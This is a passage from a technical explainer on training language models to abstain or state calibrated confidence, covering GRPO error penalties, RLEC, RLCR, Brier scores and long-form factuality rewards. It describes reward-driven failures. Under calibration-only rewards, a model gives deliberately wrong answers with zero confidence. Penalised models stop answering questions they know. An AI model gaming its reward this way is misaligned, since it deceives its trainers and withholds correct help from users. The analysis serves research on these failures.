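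Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Abstention as an Action*. When answers are rare, standard GRPO trains the model as if λ were 1, so the threshold moves to 0.5. They checked the result by training a small unit on top of a frozen Qwen model to choose between answering and abstaining, with penalties of 1, 4 and 9. When groups rarely contained more than one answer, the push towards or away from answering didn't depend on the penalty at any setting they tried.

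For questions with q between 0.5 and the intended threshold, the two effects can balance. Training makes answers rarer while they are fairly common, as intended, but makes them more common again once they drop to roughly one per group. How often the model guesses on these questions then depends on the number of rollouts per group, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

### Why models ignored the threshold in the prompt

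The same cancellation affects attempts to train one model on thresholds stated in the prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the DAPO mathematics problems. For each problem they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, told the model to answer only if it was more than t confident, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. They trained the model with GRPO for 60 steps and tested it on AIME competition problems.

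The model abstained about equally often at every threshold stated in the prompt. At t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, it abstained so much that its accuracy often fell below that of a model trained on right answers alone. At t = 1 it still gave wrong answers. Wrong answers became rarer during training, but the ratio of right to wrong answers didn't improve as the stated threshold rose.

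Wu and colleagues blamed the random thresholds for making the optimisation noisy. Mohamadi and colleagues' model also responded only weakly to stated penalties, and they argued that a model with limited capacity may have to specialise in one penalty. If either explanation were complete, changing how the algorithm computes advantages wouldn't help much.

He, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that it helps a great deal. They repeated the experiment with a different Qwen model and counted how often training produced each kind of group. Groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer. Groups with a single outcome, from which the model learns nothing, eventually became the most common, and most of the rest had two outcomes. The stated threshold therefore changed the instructions but hardly affected the updates. Their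 settings imply that the repeat ran for nearly 600 steps, so the earlier failure wasn't simply due to stopping after 60.

He et al. doubled the group size to 16 to get more groups with three outcomes. This roughly doubled the compute needed for generation, and the model still didn't distinguish between thresholds. On one of their two datasets, the groups with three outcomes still disappeared quickly. On the other, more of them survived, but the abstention rates at different thresholds still largely overlapped.

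### Restoring the penalty

RLEC, a method from He and colleagues, makes three changes to this training. First, it stops dividing by the standard deviation after subtracting the group's mean reward, so the advantages in the first table become +1.5 and −0.5 at λ = 1, and +7.5 and −2.5 at λ = 9.

That creates a new problem, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. At t = 0.99 a wrong answer costs 99 points, and a few such questions can determine the whole update. The second change therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)ᵇ, which gives

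- (1 − t)ᵇ for a right answer
- −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ for a wrong answer
- 0 for an abstention

The average reward for answering is then (1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ × (q − t). For any b, this is positive exactly when q is above t, so the ideal policy stays the same. What b changes is how much questions with high thresholds count in training:

| | Right / wrong at t = 0.5 | Gap | Right / wrong at t = 0.9 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
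| b = 0 | 1 / −1 | 2 | 1 / −9 | 10 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 1.4 | 0.32 / −2.85 | 3.2 |
| b = 1 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 | 0.1 / −0.9 | 1 |

At b = 1 no penalty is larger than 1, but the gap between right and wrong answers is the same at every threshold. A group that contains only right and wrong answers therefore carries no information about t, much as when GRPO divided by the standard deviation. The third change is a compromise that raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model gets a strong signal early on and smaller, steadier updates later.

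He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. This version provides eight paragraphs with each question, but sometimes omits one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. Thresholds ranged from 0 to 0.9. The researchers then tested the model on eight sets of questions about mathematics, science and general facts.

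As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. For a single set of 100 questions, these rates would mean going from about 55 right and 26 wrong answers to about 41 right and 10 wrong. Models trained with Wu and colleagues' method, with a fixed penalty of 1, or on right answers alone barely changed their behaviour as the threshold rose. The new method had little effect on ability. When forced to answer everything, the model trained with it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for the model trained on right answers alone.

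Removing the division is the best supported of the three changes. When He and colleagues put the division back and kept everything else, the model stopped distinguishing between thresholds. Removing it was not enough on its own, because the model also failed to distinguish them with b fixed at 1. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish them early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. The evidence for the schedule is weaker. With b fixed at 0.5, the model took about 400 steps to distinguish the thresholds, but its final calibration was slightly better than with the schedule. He and colleagues preferred the schedule because it kept overall accuracy a little higher. They ran each setting only once, so these small differences may not be reliable.

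RLEC also allows quite fine control of the model's behaviour. On AIME problems, the researchers raised the threshold in steps of 0.01 and sampled 1,024 responses per problem at each step. Abstention rose steadily, even between 0.90 and 0.95, above any threshold used in training. At low thresholds the model mostly stopped giving wrong answers and kept nearly all of its right ones.

But 81% accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 is below what the prompt required, and the shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the 4-billion-parameter model got only about 5% right when it had to answer, so it should have abstained on most questions at nearly every threshold. He and colleagues scored it over thresholds from 0 to 0.9, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. It averaged −0.11 per question, which is better than the −0.21 of the model trained only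 on right answers but worse than the 0 it would have scored by never answering. A version with 30 billion parameters averaged −0.13.

The method worked much better on HotpotQA, where accuracy fell short of the threshold by only 1 percentage point on average. The model can learn to notice that a paragraph is missing from the prompt, but a question about a stranger's birthday contains no similar sign that the model never learned the date. RLEC therefore shows that a single model can follow a stated threshold, but not yet that it can do so for the facts it is most likely to invent.

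### How a penalty can silence a model

A penalty that reaches the model at full strength can cause a different failure. Suppose λ is 4.5, which gives a threshold of about 0.82, and a training set has 100 questions. The model's q is 0.25 on 80 of them and 0.95 on the other 20.

| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the 20 known questions | +0.15 |

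A model that starts by answering every question can get 94% of the possible improvement by declining every question. To get the rest, it has to learn which questions it can answer correctly. Che and colleagues prove that a network in this position can first stop answering altogether and then take a very long time to start again.

They model the choice as a gate. For each question the network computes a number v and answers with probability P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Let m = q − λ(1 − q) be the average score for answering, and let v₀ be the value of v in the reference model. With a KL penalty of weight β, training changes v in proportion to

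P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its reference version. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both terms. As the model approaches total silence, P approaches zero, and so do both forces that could bring it back.

The table shows this for one of the known questions (q = 0.95, λ = 4.5), assuming a reference model that answers 88% of the time and a β of 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. Each number measures a push towards answering.

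| Probability of answering, P | From the reward | From the usual KL penalty | From a reversed KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.077 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00004 | 0.035 |

The last column measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the model in training. Its push doesn't vanish, because this version heavily penalises the model for almost never doing something that the reference model often does. Che and colleagues show that it would keep the answer rate above a floor roughly proportional to β. Developers normally use the other direction. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, fades along with the reward.

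This alone doesn't explain why a model would stop answering questions it knows, since the reward pushes those towards answering. If every question had its own independent v, training would settle close to the right policy. The trouble comes from what the questions share. In Che and colleagues' model,

v = w × φ + c

where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the model knows the answer, w is a weight, and c is a constant that applies to every question. In the example, the 80 hard questions push c down about 17 times as hard as the 20 known ones push it up. The constant falls quickly and takes the known questions with it. The model could still recover by making w large enough for φ to separate the two groups, but by then P(1 − P) is tiny and w grows very slowly.

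In this model, the collapse into silence therefore requires three conditions. First, answering everything must lose points on average, which means the average q of the training set is below t. Second, the questions must share a bounded signal like φ and a common constant. Third, abstaining must be a separate action that the model chooses during training.

Dividing by the standard deviation isn't one of these conditions, so removing that step doesn't prevent the collapse. Some training systems discard groups in which every rollout abstained and draw new ones, but this doesn't prevent it either. When a model answers once in a thousand rollouts, 99% of its groups of eight contain no answer. If these groups are discarded, each update needs about 125 times as many rollouts, and Che and colleagues prove that the expected push towards abstaining per rollout stays exactly the same.

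### Models that stopped answering what they knew

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. In their training mix, 80% of the questions were ones the model usually got wrong and 20% were ones it nearly always got right. Every response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for abstaining, and the abstention token ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering from the model. Their training method subtracted a mean reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so such division can't have caused the results.

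In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering, measured on 500 separate questions that the model knew well, fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002, and the model had shown no sign of recovering.

The model could still produce the right answers. When the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, between 94% and 97% of the responses were right. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, they had 95% confidence that accuracy was still above the threshold at every checkpoint they tested.

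The researchers found the cause with paired runs that used the same questions and random numbers, but set the reward advantages for the low-accuracy questions to zero and left their KL penalty in place. The median probability of answering the known questions then stayed at 1.000 in every run. In the original runs, the rewards for the low-accuracy questions had therefore made the model stop answering questions it could answer. At the end of the collapsed runs, the update from the reward was zero on a fixed test batch and the update from the KL penalty was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

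The single run with a 7-billion-parameter model went differently. Even before training, this model answered only about half of the questions it knew the answers to when it had the option to abstain. Its median probability of answering these questions dropped to around 0.0001 within ten training steps and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained about a third of the time on questions it could answer.

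Late recovery fits the theory, in which silence is a long plateau that the model can eventually leave. Mohamadi and colleagues' model also recovered in their run on logic puzzles with λ = 10, but within a few hundred steps, so the length of the plateau varies a lot between set-ups.

### Why some penalised models keep answering

TruthRL used the same kind of reward, with λ = 1, and its models kept answering questions. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because at λ = 1 the threshold is already 0.5, so the distortion GRPO causes when answers are rare makes no difference. They also suggest that answering every question may not have lost points in TruthRL, because carefully chosen questions or retrieved documents can raise a model's accuracy. In their simulations, a model with an average q of 0.55 collapsed at λ = 4.5 but not at λ = 1.

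The suggestion about accuracy doesn't fit all of TruthRL's results. On CRAG without retrieved documents, the Qwen and Llama versions trained to answer nearly every question got 35% and 43% right, so answering everything would have lost points even at λ = 1. Yet Llama trained with the penalty answered 55% of the questions, and its share of right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. These results are from test questions, and the training questions may have been easier.

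The size of the loss may matter as much as its direction. At λ = 1, a model that answers everything and gets 43% right loses 0.14 points per question, whereas in the example with λ = 4.5 it loses 2.36. The push towards silence is much weaker at λ = 1, which gives the model more time to learn which questions it knows.

Wei and colleagues' training records suggest that this happened. Abstention rose during training in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one right answer. If a constant shared by all questions had caused the change, abstention would have risen in both.

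The models trained by He and colleagues didn't stop answering either, although their penalties went up to 9. One likely reason is that about a tenth of the training questions had a threshold of zero, and for these an abstention counted as a wrong answer. Many others had thresholds low enough that answering had a better expected score than abstaining. Such questions should counteract a general drift towards abstaining, though nobody has tested this directly.

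Che and colleagues' experiments are also narrow in ways that favour a collapse. They built the training mix so that answering everything would lose points. Their models had to choose at the first token whether to answer or abstain, which closely matches the gate in their theory. The experiments don't cover how most models abstain, which is in ordinary sentences and often after some reasoning. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the recovery appeared in only one run. The proof doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to answer and to abstain, although the trained models were of this kind and still collapsed.

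However, the condition about losing points may be quite common. Che and colleagues cite AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. When it appeared in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. If the others abstain below a sharp confidence cut-off, penalised training on such questions would start by pushing them towards abstaining more. The test's questions are harder than those in most training sets, and later models may do better, so the count is weak evidence of how often a real training run would collapse.

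### Choosing a training mix and watching the run

Before training, a developer can check whether answering every question would lose points on average by testing the model on a sample of the training questions with abstention switched off and comparing its accuracy with t. In the example with 80 hard questions and 20 known ones, average accuracy is 39%, so answering everything loses points on average if the penalty is above about 0.64. To use λ = 4.5 safely by this criterion, the developer would need to raise the share of known questions from 20% to about 81%.

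Such a mix gives the model fewer chances to learn when to abstain. An alternative is to start with a low penalty and raise it once the model abstains more on hard questions than on easy ones. By then, training on the hard questions should have less effect on how the model handles the ones it knows, because it rarely answers the hard ones. This follows from the theory, but Che and colleagues didn't try it. Their own remedy trains the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applies the threshold only afterwards, so the model never chooses whether to abstain during training.

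Whatever the mix, average reward is a poor guide to whether training is working. In the example, it climbs from −2.36 to 0 if the model goes silent and to +0.15 if it learns the ideal policy, and on a graph the two curves would look almost the same. The developer should therefore log several other measurements:

- **Coverage on known questions.** Before training, set aside a few hundred questions that the model almost always gets right, and track how often it answers them. Che and colleagues counted a collapse when the median probability of answering fell below half its starting value at consecutive checkpoints, which would also work as an alarm.
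- **Forced-answer accuracy.** Make the model answer the same questions with abstention switched off. If coverage falls while this accuracy holds steady, the model is withholding what it knows. If both fall, training has damaged its ability to answer.
- **Reward composition.** Record the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions behind each average reward. A reward that rises only because abstentions are replacing answers of both kinds is a warning sign.
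- **Group composition.** Count how many groups contain one, two or three kinds of outcome. If few contain all three and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, changing λ will have little effect.
- **Response to the threshold.** If the prompt states a threshold, test each checkpoint at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Abstention rates that stay together throughout training mean that the model is ignoring the number.

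Early measurements need to be frequent, since the models in Che and colleagues' experiments stopped answering within ten steps. If coverage on known questions collapses, it is usually better to return to an earlier checkpoint and change the penalty or the mix than to wait. The 7-billion-parameter model took more than 6,000 steps to start answering again, and the smaller one still hadn't after 8,000.

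## Training the model to report its confidence

Another approach is to train the model to answer every question and state the probability, c, that its answer is right. When someone uses the model, a simple rule shows the answer if c is at least the threshold t, and "I don't know" otherwise. Because the model can't abstain during training, it can't learn to stop answering, as some penalised models did when they had that choice.

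One model can then serve users with different thresholds, and nobody has to choose an error penalty before training. But how well the rule works depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are. If the model invents a birthday and states a confidence of 0.97, the false date passes even a threshold of 0.95.

Training models to state their confidence predates the current interest in penalties. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and later work, which had mixed findings. One group found that chatbots' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, while another found that models overstated their confidence. Targets based on measured accuracy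 go out of date if the model keeps learning. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the probability the model states for each new answer against whether that answer was correct.

### Why honest probabilities score best

If the scoring simply deducted the distance between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the model would learn to state a confidence of 1 for every answer that was more likely right than wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, it would lose 0.42 points on average by stating 0.7, but only 0.30 by stating 1.

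Squaring the distance removes this incentive. The result is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. It charges (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the average charge is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − q)² is zero only when c equals q. In the example, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1.

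A scoring rule is proper if no stated probability scores better on average than the true one. Another example is the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated probability that the answer is right.

Rewarding honest probabilities doesn't by itself reward right answers. A model could give everyone's birthday as 30 February, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect Brier score. The reward therefore needs a separate term for correctness.

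### How the Brier score relates to the error penalty

Giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score is equivalent to averaging the three-outcome reward over every possible threshold. He et al. prove this in an appendix to their paper on RLEC, a method that trains a model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt.

Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Multiplying the three-outcome reward by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so any answer the rule shows earns y − t. The rule shows an answer at every threshold up to c and hides it at higher ones. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is therefore

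∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

Doubling this gives 2cy − c². Since y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the result can be rewritten as

y − (c − y)²

which is the correctness reward minus the Brier score. Some values are:

| Stated confidence c | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Stating a confidence of 0 has the same effect on the reward as abstaining, and stating 1 has the same effect as answering with an error penalty of 1.

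The average gives every threshold equal weight, so thresholds above 0.9 make up only a tenth of it. A model that states 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95 loses just 0.0016 points on average. This loss is negligible in training, but a hospital with a threshold of 0.97 would be shown answers that should have been hidden. Leaving out the factor of 1 − t would give high thresholds more weight, but a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 1 would then lose infinitely many points.

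### Training with this reward

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), uses the reward y − (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the model's stated confidence. They prove that this reward encourages both honesty and accuracy. If an answer has probability q of being right, the average reward is highest when c equals q. The average is then q², so the model earns the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

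The proof extends to other proper scoring rules with bounded penalties, as long as the reward for a right answer is large enough, but not to the logarithmic score, whose penalties are unbounded. If a right answer added 1 point to the logarithmic score, an honest answer with q = 0.2 would score −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0. The deliberate error would score higher whenever q was below about 0.65.

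Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation and without a KL penalty. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a stated confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from the modified HotpotQA dataset that was also used to train RLEC, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. Two thirds of the HotpotQA questions were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

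They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. This sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, giving larger groups more weight. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for the models trained on HotpotQA:

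| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Right answers only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The model trained only on right answers had an accuracy of 63% and an ECE of 0.37, the same ECE it would have if it claimed certainty every time. The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. RLCR did slightly better than this pair with only one model, and it lost less than a point of accuracy on HotpotQA.

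The ECE of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that stated 62.1% for every HotpotQA answer would have an ECE of zero. That model's Brier score would be about 0.235, and RLCR's was only a little better at 0.21. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 also means that it often stated more confidence in a wrong answer than in a right one.

Results in mathematics were similar. RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for training on right answers only, and reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same ECE but separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. On tests outside mathematics, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, about half that of ordinary training but still large. A short round of fine-tuning before RLCR, on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, lowered the ECE to 0.18 but also reduced accuracy on those tests from 50.9%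 to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the HotpotQA model rewarded only for correct answers to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was just 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis, which cut the length of its responses by more than half.

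They also sampled several responses to each question and added up the confidence the RLCR model gave to different answers. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar kinds of question. The total would be too high if, for example, the model stated 60% confidence that a person's birthday is 3 July in one response and 60% that it is 15 June in another.

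### How much a right answer should earn

Some earlier methods rewarded only calibration. Damani and colleagues warn that this can make a model give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, and Che and colleagues show how the incentive arises. They consider the reward

αy + 1 − (c − y)²

where α is the weight on correctness. If c stays fixed, increasing q changes the average reward at a rate of α − 1 + 2c. For an honest model, c equals q, which gives these rates:

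| Probability of being correct, q | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

With α = 0, the reward is only the Brier score and the rate at q = 0.3 is negative, so the model gets more reward by becoming less accurate. An honest model's average reward is 0.79 at q = 0.3, 0.84 at q = 0.2 and 1 at q = 0. This happens on hard questions, where accuracy most needs to improve.

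RLCR uses a weight of 1, which removes the incentive to get worse but leaves a problem at zero confidence. If a model always gets a question wrong and honestly states a confidence of 0, a lucky right answer with the same stated confidence gets no extra reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. Any weight above 1 solves this without encouraging overconfidence, because the correctness term doesn't involve c. Damani and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that the problem did little harm on their training questions, but it could matter more for facts that a model hardly ever recalls.

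Che and colleagues tested a weight of 2 on the same mix of known and hard questions that had made their other models stop answering. In three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage after applying a threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy also rose, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

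The researchers measured these models' confidence with a probe, a small linear model that they trained to turn the network's internal state after reading the question into a probability. The models never stated their confidence in words. The probe limited the smaller model, because at the start it gave high enough confidence to only 47% of a group of questions on which true accuracy was above 90%. The runs show that a network can learn from this kind of reward without ceasing to answer, but they do not show that it would write down the same probability if asked.

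In their simulations, with an error penalty of 4.5 and a strong internal signal of what the model knows, the best possible policy earned 0.199 points per question. A model that reported its confidence and had the threshold applied afterwards earned 0.194, while a model that learned to abstain during training ended up answering nothing and earned 0.

This works only if the reward changes with the stated confidence at every level. A developer who cares about only one threshold might give the same reward for every confidence below it. When Che and colleagues simulated this, the model's confidence moved to the threshold and stayed there, because lowering it further did not change the reward.

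### Comparing RLCR with RLEC

RLCR applies the threshold after the model has answered, whereas RLEC needs it in the prompt. To compare the methods, He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with each and tested them on eight question sets at thresholds from 0 to 0.9. For RLCR, they replaced an answer with an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold.

The table shows two measures averaged over the ten thresholds. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions falls below the threshold, or zero if accuracy meets it. The score is the three-outcome reward multiplied by 1 − t, as in the derivation above.

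| Model and averaging | Shortfall: RLCR / RLEC (lower is better) | Score: RLCR / RLEC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, all questions pooled | 0.090 / 0.013 | 0.235 / 0.214 |
| 4 billion parameters, each test weighted equally | 0.156 / 0.114 | 0.173 / 0.153 |
| 30 billion parameters, all questions pooled | 0.025 / 0.001 | 0.236 / 0.261 |
| 30 billion parameters, each test weighted equally | 0.092 / 0.083 | 0.146 / 0.188 |

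With the smaller model, RLEC met the thresholds more closely, but RLCR scored better. With the larger model, RLEC did better on both measures. At both sizes, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy when the models had to answer every question.

RLCR's shortfall with the smaller model may come mostly from a scoring convention. If a method answers no questions at some threshold, He and colleagues count its accuracy there as zero. At a threshold of 0.9, this adds exactly 0.090 to the average over ten thresholds. RLCR's pooled figure is also 0.090, as is its figure on four of the eight tests. The most likely explanation is that the smaller model hardly ever stated a confidence of 0.9 or more. If so, the shortfall would reflect excessive caution at one threshold rather than a tendency to show unreliable answers.

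RLEC's lead with the larger model is more relevant to fabrication, because almost all of its advantage in the equally weighted score comes from SimpleQA-Verified and AA-Omniscience, which both ask for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, RLEC scored −0.13 per question and RLCR scored −0.31. With the smaller model, RLCR was slightly ahead on both tests, so RLEC's advantage may not be reliable, especially as He and colleagues ran each setting only once.

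RLCR's stated probabilities also had only one decimal place, such as 0.8 or 0.9, although the instructions allowed any number. Thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 would therefore hide the same answers, whereas RLEC responded to threshold changes of 0.01. A developer may still prefer RLCR, because users can see the stated probability and the threshold can be changed without generating a new answer.

### Confidence in the answer or willingness to stand by it?

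The main objection to relying on a model's stated confidence is that it may reflect how committed the model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026) argues this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. If this applies to a model trained to report confidence, a confidence threshold could let through the fabrications the model is most committed to.

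Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested eight released models. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told that another decision would follow. Kumaran then showed the model its answer and asked it to either give that answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the stated confidence predicted both this choice and whether the answer was right.

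Stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence scale, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice. The same pattern held for models that reasoned before answering. For comparison, Kumaran used the probability that a model gave to its chosen option in multiple-choice questions, which predicted the choice and correctness about equally well on average. In the four models that didn't reason first, this probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

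Stated confidence would predict abstention better than correctness even if the model reported its confidence honestly. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5. Its confidence then predicts every abstention, but it can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers with a 70% chance of being right will be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder predicted whether the model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

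Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate signal of commitment, but a simpler explanation would also fit. A model might estimate imperfectly whether its answer is right, then use the same estimate to decide whether to abstain. The errors in that estimate would help predict whether the model abstains, but not whether its answer is correct. Under either explanation, the stated confidence is a weaker guide to whether the answer is correct than a user would assume.

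Kumaran also probed the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Right after the model had answered, and before it was told that it could abstain, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some of this gap is expected, because a network can't contain information about a truth it never learned. Kumaran then changed the model's internal activity along a direction associated with stated confidence, after removing the part shared with the option probabilities. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more, which is stronger evidence because it shows that the signal affects the model's behaviour as well as predicting it. Kumaran ran this experiment on only one model.

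None of these tests used a model trained with RLCR, and Kumaran suggests that better training objectives might tie confidence more closely to correctness. Damani and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this, since RLCR raised the AUROC of stated confidence on HotpotQA from 0.54 in the base model to 0.69. But Kumaran found values from 0.51 to 0.77 on different questions in models without such training. Che and colleagues acknowledge the objection. They reply that their reward compares reported confidence with correctness, but say they have not tested confidence expressed in words.

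Putting one model through Kumaran's two stages before and after RLCR would test the objection. If training ties stated confidence to the truth, that confidence should predict correctness better after RLCR, including on obscure facts, and the part of it that option probabilities can't account for should start to predict correctness. Until someone runs that test, a developer should compare stated confidence with other signals on questions with known answers. For multiple-choice questions, option probabilities may be the better guide if the model answers without reasoning first. Their advantage is less clear with reasoning models, because stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make.

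## Rewarding accuracy when there is no answer key

Penalising wrong answers and scoring stated confidence only work if the grader can tell which answers are wrong. For a birthday, a program can compare the model's date with the one in an answer key. A biography has no key, because the same person's life could be written up well in many ways, and most of what a model writes is partly right. The model can also abstain on a single detail, such as the date of birth, and still describe the rest of the person's life. Advice is even harder to grade. "You should probably rent first" isn't true or false in the way that a claim about mortgage rates is, so a grader can check only the facts behind it.

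Researchers therefore grade long answers claim by claim. FActScore, a 2023 test built around biographies, helped to establish the usual procedure:

1. A language model splits the response into atomic claims. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two claims, one about her birthplace and one about the prizes.
2. A search tool retrieves passages that might bear on each claim.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
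4. A formula turns these verdicts into one reward for the whole response.

People could check responses more reliably, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $4 per response, which is far too much for training runs that sample thousands of them.

### Why precision favours short answers

The simplest formula is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. A short answer with 4 supported claims out of 4 scores 100%, while a detailed one with 18 out of 20 scores 90%. Precision therefore favours the short answer, although the detailed one contains 14 more supported claims.

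Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already there. If the other claims are all certain, even one with a 99% chance of being true lowers it.

The three-outcome reward could apply to each claim instead, with 1 point for a true claim, −λ for a false one and 0 for one left out. The short answer then scores 4 and the long one 18 − 2λ, so the long answer is better unless a false claim does more than 7 times as much harm as a true one does good. But a model could raise this total by adding true statements that nobody asked for, so the reward also has to depend on relevance.

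### Adding detail and relevance

The first methods used claim-level scores to choose training examples. In 2023, Tian and colleagues used FActScore to build pairs of responses, one more factual than the other, for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to prefer the better response in each pair. The pairs don't change as the model learns, so they can't correct errors that appear later in training.

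Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used the score as a live reward. For a response with T claims, of which F are supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + a × ln(1 + F) + b × R

where R is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b control how much detail and relevance count. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 3,000 prompts, then trained it with GRPO on another 4,000. Running the checks in parallel cut the time to verify a response from about two minutes to under five seconds.

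These are averages over six tests of long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

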